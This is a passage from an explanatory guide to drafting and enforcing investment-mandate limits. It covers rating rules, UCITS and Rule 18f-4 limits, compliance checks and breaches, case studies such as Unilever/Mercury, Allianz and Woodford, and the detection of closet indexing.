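| Action on breach | If the manager's own trade caused the breach, it reverses the trade and bears any loss. If a downgrade or price move caused it, the manager reports it within two business days, buys no more high-yield bonds and complies again within 120 days. |

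The next table shows two $100 million portfolios whose managers could both claim to have 92 percent in investment grade.

| Holding ($ million) | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds that all three agencies rate investment grade | 92 | 78 |
| Bonds that one agency rates BBB− and the other two rate BB+ | 0 | 8 |
| An "investment-grade" fund with half its money in high yield | 0 | 6 |
| High-yield bonds | 8 | 8 |
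| **Investment grade under the testable rule** | **92** | **81** |

Portfolio A passes and portfolio B fails by 9 points. Under the original wording, B's manager could have relied on each bond's highest rating and the fund's name, and the owner would have had little basis to object.

There is no standard way to combine ratings. According to the ECB's *Understanding what happens when "angels fall"* (2020), some index providers use the average of the three agencies' ratings, some the median and some the lowest, so one index can include a bond that another excludes. Ambrose, Helwege and Cai suggest that institutions' rules on holdings may take effect only when a bond loses its last investment-grade rating, which amounts to using the highest rating. If the mandate doesn't specify a method, the manager will probably choose the one that suits it.

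Whether a limit uses purchase cost or market value can matter just as much. Under a 5 percent issuer cap based on purchase cost, a manager may keep a holding that has tripled in price and now makes up almost 14 percent of the portfolio. Under a cap based on market value, the manager may have to sell some of its best investments. An owner that cares about losses should use market value, because that is the amount it can lose.

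A clause can contain a number and still be hard to test. One of the *Model Mandate*'s examples requires at least 50 percent of the assets to be in "Sustainable Development Investments", meaning investments that contribute positively to the UN's development goals. The threshold and denominator are clear, but two honest people could disagree about which companies qualify. Another example excludes companies that a named data provider has found in violation of the UN Global Compact, a set of principles for business. This rule is easy to check, but the owner depends on the provider's judgement.

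A manager can follow even a well-written rule while defeating its purpose, by taking risks the rule doesn't measure. Both portfolios, for example, could hold only the riskiest bonds within each rating.

### Hard limits and soft limits

The *Model Mandate*'s exclusion clause is a hard limit, because the manager "shall not" make the forbidden investments. Its clause on portfolio turnover, the rate at which a manager replaces its holdings, is a soft limit. The owner and the manager agree on an expected range, and the manager reports the actual figure and explains any result outside the range. Unusually high turnover may mean the manager has little conviction, and unusually low turnover may mean it has stopped paying attention. Either could also be sensible in an unusual market, so ICGN and the GISD Alliance let the manager explain.

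A hard limit makes sense when no explanation could justify crossing it and the manager can always avoid doing so. Bans on particular assets usually meet both conditions. Limits that depend on an estimate, such as tracking error or liquidity, often don't meet the second, because the estimate can change overnight without a trade. An owner can combine hard and soft limits. With a soft limit of 4 percent on each issuer and a hard limit of 5 percent, the manager has to justify any position above 4 percent while it still has time to reduce it without rushing.

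Soft limits work only if the owner questions the manager's explanations for exceeding them. If the owner accepts every explanation, the manager has no reason to stay within the limit.

### Precise rules and broad standards

A term's precision does not determine whether it is hard or soft. The turnover clause is precise but soft, and a duty to act prudently is binding even though it is vague.

A precise rule, such as a 5 percent cap, takes effort to write, but software can then easily check every order against it. A standard such as prudence takes one sentence to write, but applying it may require an expert to work out what the manager knew and what a competent manager would have done. Rules are therefore better for questions that arise with every trade, and standards for situations nobody foresaw.

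Suppose a manager with a 5 percent issuer cap puts 5 percent in each of six companies that sell nearly everything they make to the same carmaker. The companies are in different industries, so the portfolio meets its sector caps too. If the carmaker fails, companies that make up 30 percent of the portfolio could lose nearly all their sales, even though the manager has followed every rule. The owner could add a rule about shared customers, but would then need similar rules about shared lenders, suppliers and governments.

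A duty of care covers all of these cases. Under the *Model Mandate*, the manager must ensure that its staff apply "due care and diligence" in following the agreed policies. PRI, a network of investors that promotes responsible investment, uses the same phrase in its sample clauses. But a standard like this usually helps the owner only after a loss, and only if the owner can show that a careful manager would have noticed the danger. It can also make managers too cautious, because if they don't know how someone will later judge an unusual investment, they have a reason to buy what everyone else is buying.

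Owners can make standards easier to apply by requiring regular evidence. Both sets of clauses require the manager to report on how it carried out its duties, and PRI's also give the client access to the manager's staff and systems. FCLTGlobal recommends agreeing beforehand what would trigger a performance review outside the normal schedule. Its list of indicators an owner might monitor includes turnover, leverage, drawdowns (falls from an earlier peak) and active share (how much a portfolio differs from its benchmark). An owner could use these indicators as precise tests of when to question the manager, and still judge the manager's answers by a broad standard.

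### Two limits set by law

Lawmakers face the same drafting problems when they write limits for thousands of funds. EU retail funds, known as UCITS, must follow the 5/10/40 rule, which the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, publishes as *Article 52*. A fund may put no more than 5 percent of its assets in securities from one issuer. National governments may raise this limit to 10 percent, but the holdings that each exceed 5 percent may then total no more than 40 percent of the fund's assets.

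A fund that follows the rule therefore needs at least 16 issuers if it holds only ordinary shares and corporate bonds, for example four holdings of 10 percent and twelve of 5 percent. But if one of the twelve rises 4 percent in price while the other holdings stay flat, it passes the 5 percent threshold. Its entire weight then counts towards the 40 percent limit, and the total jumps from 40 to about 45 percent. A slightly less concentrated portfolio would avoid this problem.

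Companies within the same corporate group count as one issuer, so a fund cannot get around the limit by spreading its investment among them. The cap may go up to 35 percent for government bonds. According to the April 2026 text of the UCITS Directive on EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of laws, funds that copy an index may put up to 20 percent in one issuer where the national government allows it. An active fund is limited to 10 percent, so if one company makes up 12 percent of its benchmark, the fund must be at least 2 points underweight, whatever its manager thinks of the company.

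The European Commission has proposed extending the 20 percent limit to funds managed by reference to a recognised index, according to Simmons & Simmons' *European Commission proposes further changes to UCITS Directive* (2026). It also proposed raising a 10 percent limit on debt from a single issuer to 15 percent for securitisations, which are bonds backed by pools of loans. This appears to be a separate rule that limits the share of an issuer's debt a fund may own, rather than the share of the fund's assets invested in that debt. A draft report for the European Parliament (June 2026) proposed deleting the recital that explains the increase. The law firm expected any agreed changes to take effect no earlier than the third quarter of 2028.

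In the US, Rule 18f-4 limits the risk that a fund takes through derivatives. The July 2026 text is in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), under *Exemption from the requirements of section 18 and section 61*. The rule uses value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed in only 1 out of 100 periods of 20 trading days. An ordinary mutual fund's value-at-risk may not be more than twice that of a suitable index or of its own portfolio without the derivatives. If neither comparison is suitable, the limit is 20 percent of the fund's net assets.

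The relative test limits a fund's leverage and the absolute test limits its likely loss, so they work very differently when markets become turbulent. If returns follow a bell curve, a share index with an annual volatility of 15 percent has a value-at-risk of about 10 percent, and a fund that tracks it could roughly double its exposure under either test. If volatility rises to 30 percent, the fund's value-at-risk at that doubled exposure is almost 40 percent. The relative test would still allow the position, but the absolute test would require the fund to give up nearly all its leverage.

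Neither test keeps a fund close to its index. A fund that sold the whole index short would have about the same value-at-risk as the index, so it would easily pass the relative test.

| | 5/10/40 rule | Rule 18f-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Money in each issuer's securities | Value-at-risk of the whole portfolio |
| Denominator | The fund's assets | The reference portfolio's value-at-risk, or the fund's net assets |
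| Data | Holdings, prices and a list of corporate groups | A risk model and at least three years of market data |
| Derivatives | Separate caps on exposure to each counterparty | Included in the model |
| After a breach | If the cause was beyond the fund's control, it must make the repair a priority when it sells | The fund must comply again promptly, and report to its board if this takes more than five business days |

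The 5/10/40 rule can be checked by an outsider with a spreadsheet, but it does not show whether the issuers' securities tend to fall together. Rule 18f-4 takes this into account but relies on a model. To guard against manipulation of the model, the rule requires a fund to compare it with actual gains and losses at least weekly and to put someone other than the portfolio manager in charge of derivatives risk. The fund also generally cannot choose an index run by its own affiliate unless the index is widely used. Funds with derivatives exposure of no more than 10 percent of net assets are exempt from the test if they have written policies for managing the risk.

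### When many owners share a hard limit

A minimum credit rating can protect one owner but cause losses when many owners have the same rule. Insurance companies are the best-known example, because regulators either forbid them to hold high-yield bonds or make them hold much more capital against them. In *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets* (2009, an early version of an article published in 2011), Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad studied 1,179 American bonds that lost their investment-grade status between 2001 and 2005. Insurers owned about a third of all investment-grade corporate bonds, so when one insurer had to sell, many natural buyers could not buy.

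The study matched insurers' trades with data on their financial strength and found that insurers with less capital to spare were more likely to sell a downgraded bond immediately. In the first three weeks after a downgrade, the median bond fell by more than 11 percent relative to what market movements predicted, but it had recovered most of this by week 16. An insurer that sold a $1 million holding in the third week would therefore have lost about $110,000, most of which it could have avoided by waiting.

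Bonds fell more when the insurers holding them were under greater pressure to sell. Over five weeks, bonds held by insurers with low capital ratios fell more than 14 percent, while those held by insurers with high ratios fell less than 8 percent.

A downgrade is also bad news about the company, which could explain part of the fall but would not by itself explain why the price recovered. Ellul and colleagues also looked at bonds that were downgraded but remained investment grade, and at very large sales unrelated to ratings. Neither group showed a comparable fall and recovery.

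Another version of the study, *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market* (2009), found that many downgraded bonds had no strong price reaction, and that the effect was concentrated in those that insurers were likely to be forced to sell. The amounts sold were fairly small compared with insurers' total holdings.

These insurers were responding to regulation, but private mandates can create the same pressure. According to Khan's summary of *The Impact of Fallen Angels on Investment Grade Corporate Bonds Portfolios* (2015), Bolognesi, Ferro and Zuccheri found abnormal losses on euro bonds around downgrades and attributed them to selling by institutions allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds.

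The problem may have become smaller since then. Advisor.ca's *When bond ratings slip, investors shrug* (2021) reported on a Moody's study of nearly 700 companies that lost their investment-grade status between 2000 and 2020. Bond prices had reacted less to these downgrades since 2010.

The ECB suggested that flexible mandates soften the effect of forced sales. Many funds can keep a downgraded bond for some time, and funds define investment grade differently, so they do not all sell at once. The ECB found that most of the rise in a company's credit risk premium came before the downgrade, and that the market reacted only slightly immediately afterwards. It warned that this evidence might not apply to a severe crisis with many downgrades at once.

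This is why the testable rule above gives the manager 120 days (about 17 weeks) to sell after a downgrade, slightly longer than the typical recovery in the study of insurers. The manager can still sell on the first day if it thinks the company is failing. Waiting also has risks. In Moody's data cited by the ECB, 12 percent of downgraded companies defaulted over a 20-year period, while nearly a quarter returned to investment grade.

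Giving every mandate the same 120-day deadline might only delay the forced sales by four months. An owner that trusts its manager could instead ban new purchases of high-yield bonds and set no deadline for selling existing ones, but require the manager to explain in writing each month why it is keeping them. This would turn the hard limit into a soft one for downgraded bonds, and the owner would need someone able to judge the manager's reasons.

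## Checking compliance and dealing with breaches

The 120-day rule for downgraded bonds works only if someone notices the downgrade, tells the owner and starts counting the days. In a separate account, the manager's compliance staff run most of the tests, the custodian supplies its own list of the holdings, the owner decides how to respond to a breach, and an auditor periodically checks that the procedure works.

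| Step | Who does it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Compliance staff; the owner confirms their reading | Turn each guideline into a formula that uses named data |
| Check orders | The manager's trading system | Block or flag any order that would break a rule |
| Check holdings | The custodian or another outside firm | Run the tests again on the holdings at the close of business |
| Classify | Compliance staff; the owner may dispute the result | Decide whether the breach was active or passive |
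| Notify | Compliance staff | Tell the owner the size, date and cause |
| Cure | Manager | Bring the portfolio back within the rule by a deadline |
| Compensate | The manager pays; the owner checks the sum | Make good any loss from an active breach |
| Record | Compliance staff; the auditor takes samples | Log the breach and how the parties resolved it |

### Coding the rules

To test a 5 percent cap on any one issuer, the software adds up the value of every security from the same corporate group and divides the total by the value of the portfolio. It needs the holdings, their prices, and a table linking each security to its parent company.

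The code is an interpretation of the contract, so the owner should see the formula in writing and agree to it. Compliance staff can then test the code on invented portfolios. For example, a portfolio with 3 percent in a company's shares and 2.5 percent in its subsidiary's bonds should fail. If it passes, the software is treating the subsidiary as a separate issuer. Staff should repeat these tests whenever they change the software or data supplier.

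Nobody can fully turn a standard such as prudence into code, so a person has to periodically review the clauses that set such standards. The compliance report should list these clauses with the reviewer's name and the review date. Otherwise, a report of "no breaches" may cover only the rules that the software can test.

### Checking orders and holdings

Suppose a $100 million account has $4.8 million, or 4.8 percent, in one company, and the manager enters an order for another $300,000, paid for with the account's cash. The pre-trade check adds the order to the existing holding, calculates a new weight of 5.1 percent, and blocks the order because it would exceed the 5 percent limit. The largest order it would allow is $200,000.

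The check also has to count orders the manager has sent but not yet completed. If two colleagues each order $150,000 of the shares on the same morning, either order alone would take the holding to 4.95 percent, but together they would take it to 5.1 percent.

A pre-trade check relies on the manager's record of what the account owns. Suppose someone books a $400,000 purchase of the same shares to the wrong client. The manager's record still shows 4.8 percent, while the custodian's shows 5.2. Repeating the test on the manager's record would find nothing, so the post-trade check should start from the custodian's record. The two firms also need to compare their records every day and explain each difference.

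A second compliance check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each check misses one breach in ten and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if they miss the same breaches because they use the same faulty data file, one in ten will still go undetected.

The people who run the tests also need some independence, because compliance staff who report to the portfolio manager will find it hard to block that person's orders. If the management firm has to pay for losses from active breaches, it has a reason to call a breach passive, so the owner should be able to see the trades and prices behind each classification.

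### Active and passive breaches

Suppose the $4.8 million holding now rises by 10 percent while the rest of the account is unchanged. The holding is then worth $5.28 million in a portfolio of $100.48 million, or about 5.25 percent. This is a passive breach, which no pre-trade check could have prevented because there was no order to block.

| Starting from 4.8 percent | New weight | Type of breach |
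|---|---|---|
| The share rises 10 percent | 5.25% | Passive |
| The owner withdraws $5 million and the manager sells only other holdings | 5.05% | Passive, but avoidable |
| The manager buys $300,000 more | 5.10% | Active |
| The share rises 10 percent and the manager then buys $50,000 more | 5.30% | Passive, then active |

The withdrawal shows that the distinction is not always clear. The owner's request caused the outflow, but the manager chose what to sell. Selling the same proportion of every holding would have kept this one at 4.8 percent. A mandate should therefore specify how to classify a breach that follows a withdrawal.

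After the 10 percent rise, the manager has to sell about $256,000 of the shares to get back to 5 percent. If it sells exactly that much, any further rise relative to the rest of the portfolio will cause another breach, so some managers may prefer to sell a little more.

### Grace periods

A grace period is the time the mandate allows for curing a passive breach. Its length should depend on how much a hurried sale would cost. If the shares trade easily and selling them costs 0.2 percent, the manager can cure this breach immediately for about $500. If the holding is a thinly traded bond that sells for 3 percent less in a hurry, the cost is about $7,700. If forced sales have pushed the price down by 11 percent, as happened to the typical downgraded bond in the study of American insurers, the cost is about $28,000.

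Waiting leaves the owner with more money in one company than it agreed to. If the price falls by 20 percent during the grace period, the owner loses about $51,000 on the part above the cap. It would gain if the price rose, so waiting adds risk but not necessarily an expected loss. A few days are enough to sell the excess for most large listed shares.

During the grace period, the trading system should block any purchase that would make the breach worse. A manager that needs more time should have to ask the owner before the deadline. An active breach should have no grace period, because the manager could have avoided it. The manager should reverse the trade as soon as it finds the mistake, unless the owner agrees that waiting would be cheaper.

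### Repaying losses

Suppose a coding error lets the manager buy 10,000 shares too many at $50 each. The manager finds the error a week later, when the price is $47, and sells them. It then reimburses the account for the $30,000 loss plus trading costs. If the price had risen to $53, the owner would have kept the $30,000 gain.

This one-sided rule leaves the manager with nothing to gain from a breach. Some managers may ask to offset gains against losses, but that weakens the rule. A manager that made $40,000 on one breach and lost $30,000 on another would then pay nothing, even though it broke the mandate twice.

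The parties have to agree on how to measure the loss from a breach. Suppose a manager buys $500,000 more of a company's shares than the mandate allows, and the extra shares lose $30,000 in a week. If the whole market fell by 4 percent that week, the same money in permitted shares would have lost about $20,000, so the breach itself cost the owner only about $10,000. If the extra shares instead held their value while the market rose by 4 percent, the account would show no loss, but the owner would have missed a gain of about $20,000. The contract should specify whether to compare the shares' value with their purchase price or with the market's return, before anyone knows which side the choice will favour.

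The manager is not normally liable for losses from a passive breach, but a mandate can make it liable for those that arise after the grace period ends. The log therefore needs to record both when the breach began and when someone found it. A three-month gap between the two dates means that a check meant to run daily was not working. An auditor can recalculate a sample of log entries from the custodian's records, and can also check a sample of days with no logged breach for any that were missed.

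### How checks fail

Even a correctly coded rule can miss a breach if the data about a security is wrong. If an agency downgrades a bond on Monday and the data supplier's file still shows the old rating on Friday, every portfolio that holds the bond will pass the rating test all week. The post-trade check will repeat the mistake if it uses the same file.

Stale prices are a particular problem for holdings that rarely trade. Suppose a private company makes up 4.5 percent of a portfolio at last year's valuation, and new investors have since paid 30 percent more for its shares. Its real weight is about 5.8 percent, but the test still shows 4.5 percent.

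Someone may also supply false valuations deliberately. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2022), alleged in a complaint that James Velissaris, founder of the fund manager Infinity Q, forged trade confirmations to persuade the auditor that the funds' valuations were reasonable. An auditor can guard against such forgery by asking the bank on the other side of the trade to confirm its terms directly.

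Most trading systems need a way to release a blocked order, because a data error may have caused the block. Each override should require a written reason and approval from someone who does not run the portfolio. A portfolio manager who ignores a correct warning is harder to deal with. The SEC (2020) alleged that this happened at a fund run by Edward Walczak, which regularly breached its own risk measures. In December 2016 his assistant proposed accepting a loss of $167 million to avoid losing a further $500 million. According to the complaint, Walczak followed neither this advice nor the risk procedures he had described to investors. The fund's staff and risk measures detected the danger, but apparently nobody could make him act.

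A firm can also run stress tests every day and report a loss estimate that doesn't come from them. LJM, another American fund manager, told investors that one of its funds might lose 20 percent on the worst day. Its software produced stress tests every trading day, but the SEC (2021) alleged that LJM instead made this estimate by doubling the fund's worst actual one-day loss, about 9 percent, and rounding up. LJM could have truthfully told an owner that it ran stress tests, so an owner also needs to see the results and trace the reported figure back to them.

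### Unilever and Mercury: was the downside limit a duty?

In 2001 the High Court in London came close to deciding whether a manager can be liable for falling too far behind its benchmark. Unilever's pension fund had hired Mercury Asset Management, which later became part of Merrill Lynch, to run about £1 billion. According to reports cited in PLANSPONSOR's *In Depth*, the contract required Mercury to beat its benchmark by 1 percent and trail it by no more than 3 percent over any four consecutive quarters.

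| Period | Portfolio | Benchmark | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9.9% | 17.8% | −7.9 |
| First quarter of 1998 | 9.8% | 11.2% | −1.4 |
| Both together | 20.7% | 31.0% | −10.3 |

Unilever's fund put the total shortfall at 10.5 percent, dismissed Mercury and sued it for £130 million. The fund's lawyers argued Mercury had aimed at the wrong target when setting the portfolio's risk, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Performance Targets Questioned in Unilever Suit* (2001). Merrill Lynch denied negligence, blamed extraordinary market conditions and countersued for £580,000 in unpaid fees, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Unilever, Merrill Come to Terms on Landmark Suit*.

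The account had made money in 1997, so the dispute was about relative performance. A manager can guarantee never to trail a benchmark by more than 3 points only by more or less copying it, which would rule out beating it by 1 point. The clause makes more sense as an instruction about how much risk to take than as a guarantee.

Suppose Mercury expected to beat its benchmark by 1 point a year and read the clause as allowing a shortfall of more than 3 points in one year out of 20. If its returns relative to the benchmark were normally distributed, the tracking error should have been about 2.4 percent. At that level, a year as bad as 1997 would happen about once in 8,000 years. With a tracking error of 6 percent, it would happen about once in 14 years, but the portfolio would also break the 3-point limit in one year out of four.

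A result like this strongly suggests that the portfolio carried more risk than the clause allowed. It does not show that Mercury was careless, because a careful manager can use a risk model that turns out to be wrong. To prove negligence, Unilever's fund would have needed evidence of how Mercury measured and supervised the risk at the time.

Griffiths (2001), in *Unilever fund chief 'ignored warnings'*, reported that lawyers also challenged the fund's own monitoring, asking its chief investment officer why she had not reacted to a report of bad performance more than a year before the fund dismissed Mercury. If an owner receives a warning and says nothing, the manager can more easily argue later that the owner accepted the risk.

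The two sides settled during the trial in December 2001. Merrill Lynch admitted no liability, and the reported payment was more than £70 million, according to the law firm CMS. Because the case ended before judgment, as vLex's *Negligence Actions Against Pension Fund Managers* noted, the court never ruled on what the downside limit meant. Many people expected the settlement to lead to a flood of similar claims, but according to CMS, the only other claim reported to have recovered any money was brought by the pension fund of the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, also against Mercury.

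An owner can avoid this uncertainty by writing down what the limit requires. The mandate could set a tracking-error limit for the manager to follow and a separate soft limit, under which a shortfall of 3 points over four quarters triggers a written explanation and a meeting.

### Allianz: altered risk reports

Unilever's fund knew that it was behind its benchmark, but investors in Allianz Global Investors' Structured Alpha funds received false information about the funds' risk. These American funds traded options, and their managers promised to hold particular hedges that would gain value in a sudden crash and offset part of the losses. By the end of 2019, about 114 institutional investors, including many pension funds, had invested about $11 billion in the strategy, according to the SEC (2022).

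The promised hedges became more expensive in late 2015. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Portfolio Managers and Allianz Global Investors U.S. Charged*, the lead manager, Gregoire Tournant, then secretly bought cheaper ones that gave much less protection. The managers also altered the reports that would have shown the difference.

| Report to investors | True figure | Altered figure | What the managers did |
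|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in a simulated market crash | 42.15% | 4.15% | Deleted a 2 |
| Loss on one actual day | 18.26% | 9.26% | Halved the 18 |

The SEC gives these figures to 13 decimal places, and the digits after the decimal point are the same before and after the alteration, so someone had run the calculation correctly and then changed the result. A better risk model would not have helped an investor that received its output only through the portfolio managers.

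Allianz told investors in its marketing that it monitored the risk at two levels, within the investment team and across the firm. Tournant called the parent company a "master cop". Yet the Justice Department found that nobody in risk or compliance checked, or was responsible for checking, whether the hedges were within the promised range. The SEC also said in its order against the firm that the portfolio managers had considerable discretion and limited day-to-day supervision.

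The promise about hedges was precise enough that someone outside the investment team could have tested it by comparing the custodian's list of options with the range in the marketing material. The investors could not easily do this themselves because they held shares in private funds instead of separate accounts. But they could have asked for a report directly from the custodian or the fund's administrator, or for evidence that a named person in Allianz's compliance department ran the test.

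When markets crashed at the start of the pandemic in March 2020, the funds lost more than $7 billion in market value. Some lost over 90 percent, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2022). It also reported that the managers had failed to consistently apply a risk programme designed around the largest client's concerns. So even an owner with enough bargaining power to obtain its own safeguards needed a way to check that the managers were using them.

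The American subsidiary admitted breaking securities law and agreed to plead guilty to fraud. It and its parent, Allianz, agreed to pay more than $5 billion in restitution. The SEC obtained final judgments against Tournant and two colleagues in November 2025, according to its *Gregoire P. Tournant; Trevor L. Taylor; Stephen G. Bond-Nelson* (2025). Investors recovered much of their money because Allianz was large enough to pay. A contractual right to compensation is worth less against a firm with few assets.

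### Woodford: within the limit but unable to pay

The Woodford Equity Income Fund was a British retail fund run by Neil Woodford, one of the country's best-known managers. As a UCITS fund, it could put no more than 10 percent of its assets in unlisted securities. Some of the private companies it owned listed on the Guernsey exchange, which allowed the fund to count their shares as listed but did little to help it find buyers for them.

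Withdrawals and new listings can affect compliance with such a limit. Suppose investors withdraw £50 million from a £100 million fund, and the manager raises all of it by selling the shares that are easiest to sell.

| Share of the fund | At the start | After the withdrawals | After the private companies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted | 9% | 18% | 0% |
| Listed but rarely traded | 21% | 42% | 60% |
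| Easy to sell | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Within the 10 percent limit? | Yes | No | Yes |

The listings cure the breach, but the fund has no more easily saleable assets than before. If investors withdraw another £20 million, the manager will have to sell all of those assets. A separate limit on the share of the fund that the manager could sell within a few days would have shown the problem getting worse.

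The real fund's assets fell from more than £10.1 billion in May 2017 to £3.6 billion shortly before it suspended withdrawals in June 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British fund managers, concluded that in the 11 months before the suspension, Woodford and his firm sold too many easy-to-sell investments and bought ones that were harder to sell. When the fund suspended withdrawals, it could have sold only 8 percent of its investments within seven days, although the rules entitled investors to their money within four.

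Link Fund Solutions, the fund's authorised corporate director, was legally responsible for supervising the manager. Link raised concerns about liquidity with Woodford's firm, but the FCA found that Link's own oversight was also inadequate, according to CMS's *FCA: Final Notice*. The regulator secured a £230 million redress scheme for investors trapped in the fund. It also criticised Woodford for refusing to accept that overseeing the fund's liquidity was part of his job. When two firms share responsibility for a limit, the contract should specify which of them must act, and by when, if the limit is at risk of being breached.

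In 2025 the FCA decided to fine Woodford £5.9 million and his firm £40 million, and to ban him from managing retail investors' money and holding senior roles. These findings are provisional, and Woodford and the firm dispute them. They have taken the case to the Upper Tribunal, which will consider it afresh, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Woodford Investment Management*. In June 2026 the FCA also opened a civil case unrelated to the fund, accusing Woodford and his new investment platform, W4.0, of operating without authorisation, according to Investment Week's *Neil Woodford and W4.0 to face FCA civil case* (2026).

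### What dismissing a manager achieves

After dismissing Mercury, Unilever's fund gave the money to J.P. Morgan. It dropped that firm too after two years of underperformance, as Just Food reported during the trial. One case is weak evidence, but the larger studies also suggest that changing managers does not usually improve returns.

Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, examined decisions by 3,400 American pension funds and similar owners from 1994 to 2003. The owners tended to hire managers that had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but on average this lead did not continue. Owners dismissed managers for many reasons, including poor performance. Dismissed managers' later returns were typically close to the benchmark and sometimes above it.

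CXO Advisory's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* gives figures from an earlier draft of the study, which covered 8,204 hirings and 910 dismissals.

| Decision | Return above benchmark, previous three years | Return above benchmark, next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hired for domestic shares | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Hired for international shares | 15.5% | 9.8% |
| Dismissed for poor returns | A shortfall too small to rule out chance | 4.3% |

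The draft also matched 660 dismissals with the hiring of a replacement and found that the owners would have earned more on average by keeping the old manager, even before counting switching costs of perhaps 1 to 2 percent. The published article concludes more cautiously that the returns would have been no different. Either way, the average owner got no higher return for the cost of switching, which on a $100 million account would be $1 to $2 million, or three to seven years of fees at 0.3 percent.

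Luck can explain much of this pattern, since three years of results are weak evidence of skill. Managers hired for international shares were an exception, keeping more than half of their earlier lead. In the draft, large owners' new managers also stayed ahead by 3.2 percent over three years, so some owners may choose better than others.

In *Choosing Investment Managers*, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2024) studied 5,245 hiring decisions by 1,336 American asset owners between 2002 and 2017. They compared each new manager with others the owner could have hired for the same mandate, but did not retest dismissals. In the three years after hiring, the chosen managers earned 0.93 percent less than those alternatives. Public pension funds accounted for the whole shortfall, and other owners did about as well as if they had picked at random.

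Goyal and colleagues also found that managers with personal connections to an owner were about 18 percent more likely to be hired. Managers in the top quarter of past performance were about 29 percent more likely to be hired than those in the bottom quarter. The connected managers did not later earn higher returns or charge lower fees. An owner that dismisses a manager may therefore be no better at choosing the replacement than it was at choosing the original manager.

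These studies measure returns, so they cannot show how much a credible threat of dismissal improves the conduct of managers who keep their jobs, or what an owner saves by leaving a manager that conceals its risks. Structured Alpha had attracted $11 billion by the end of 2019, and an investor who judged it on its reported returns would have had little reason to leave before the crash. An altered report or a repeatedly ignored limit can justify dismissal even when returns are good, because the owner can no longer rely on what the manager tells it. If a manager promptly reports an isolated breach and covers the loss, dismissing it would probably cost the owner more than the breach did.

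## Finding conduct that keeps the rules and defeats their purpose

A manager can fail an owner without breaching any guideline. It may charge for active management while taking almost no active risk, raise its risk when it falls behind, hide the risk of a rare disaster, or buy the riskiest assets the guidelines allow. Every order passes the pre-trade check, so the owner has to look for other signs.

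### Closet indexing

To detect closet indexers, who charge active fees for a near copy of the benchmark, Cremers and Petajisto (2007), in *How Active Is Your Fund Manager?*, introduced active share:

Active share = ½ × Σ|w − w_B|,

where w is a holding's weight in the portfolio and w_B its weight in the benchmark. The sum counts every overweight position and the matching underweight ones, so the formula halves it. A fund that copies its benchmark has an active share of zero, and a fund that holds nothing from the benchmark has 100 percent. If a manager drops half of a 500-share index by weight and puts the money in the other half, active share is 50 percent.

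Tracking error alone can be misleading. Suppose a benchmark holds 500 companies in equal amounts, half in each of two industries. Each company's return is the sum of a company-specific part with an annual volatility of 30 percent and an industry part with an annual volatility of 15 percent, all independent of one another.

| Manager | Holdings | Active share | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock picker | 50 companies from each industry, equally weighted | 80% | 2.7% |
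| Industry bettor | All 500 companies, with 65 percent in one industry | 15% | 3.2% |
| Closet indexer | 175 companies from each industry, equally weighted | 30% | 0.9% |

The stock picker has rejected four-fifths of the benchmark, yet its tracking error is lower than the industry bettor's because its risk is spread across many small bets. The closet indexer scores low on both active share and tracking error. An owner needs both measures to identify closet indexers, because active share alone would also flag the industry bettor.

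Cremers and Petajisto found that American equity funds with a tracking error of 4 to 6 percent had active shares anywhere from 30 to 100 percent. Funds with an active share between 20 and 60 percent held about 30 percent of all fund assets in 2003, compared with almost none in the 1980s. Excluding index funds, fees hardly varied with active share.

Suppose the closet indexer in the table charges 0.3 percent on $100 million and an index fund would charge 0.05 percent. The owner pays an extra $250,000 a year, but only $30 million of the portfolio differs from the benchmark, so the extra fee is 0.83 percent of that active part. If the stock picker charged the same fee, the extra would be 0.31 percent of its active part. With an information ratio of 0.2, the closet indexer would beat the benchmark by about 0.18 points before fees, which is less than the extra 0.25 points it charges.

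Researchers disagree about whether a high active share predicts good returns. Cremers and Petajisto report that between 1980 and 2003, the funds with the highest active share beat their benchmarks by more than 1.1 percentage points a year after costs, while those with the lowest trailed by 1.4 to 1.8 points. Tracking error by itself was unrelated to returns.

In *Deactivating Active Share* (2016), Frazzini, Friedman and Pomorski of the fund manager AQR reanalysed the data and found that active share was correlated with differences in benchmark returns but did not predict the funds' own returns. Among funds with the same benchmark, higher active share was as likely to accompany worse performance as better. AQR sells investment products and has an interest in the question, but comparing funds with the same benchmark is the right approach for an owner that has already chosen its market.

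The finding about closet indexers is better supported. Before expenses, the least active funds earned close to their benchmarks' returns, so expenses explain most of their shortfall. A portfolio that resembles the index will earn roughly the index return minus the fee, whether or not stock pickers can outperform.

Before accusing a manager of closet indexing, an owner should check whether the mandate forces the manager to do it. A manager with a tracking-error limit of 1 percent and narrow industry bands can do little else. If the manager has plenty of room to deviate from the benchmark and doesn't use it, one explanation is that a benchmark-based bonus gives it an incentive to understate its information. Dybvig and colleagues propose extra pay for acting on strong signals, but this may also attract managers who only pretend to have them.

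A minimum active share is simpler, but a manager can easily meet it without any research by swapping some of the index's shares for similar ones outside it. The owner could instead pay an index fee on the whole account and an active fee only on the part that differs from the benchmark. That removes the gain from copying the index, but it also rewards the manager for any difference, justified or not. A cleaner solution is to put most of the money in an index fund and give the manager a smaller account with a wider limit. The owner then has to run two accounts and tolerate larger swings in the active one.

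### Raising the stakes after poor results

A manager that has fallen behind may have little to lose. If new money flows to the year's winners, and the consequences are about the same for a shortfall of 3 points as for one of 10, the manager gains from taking a larger gamble. A pension fund creates the same incentive if it dismisses any manager that is behind its benchmark at year-end.

Suppose a manager is 3 points behind at the end of June. It has no special information, so it can change only the size of its bets in the second half of the year.

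| Annualised tracking error from July | Chance of catching up by December | Chance of finishing at least 10 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, as before | 1.7% | Almost none |
| 3% | 7.9% | 0.05% |
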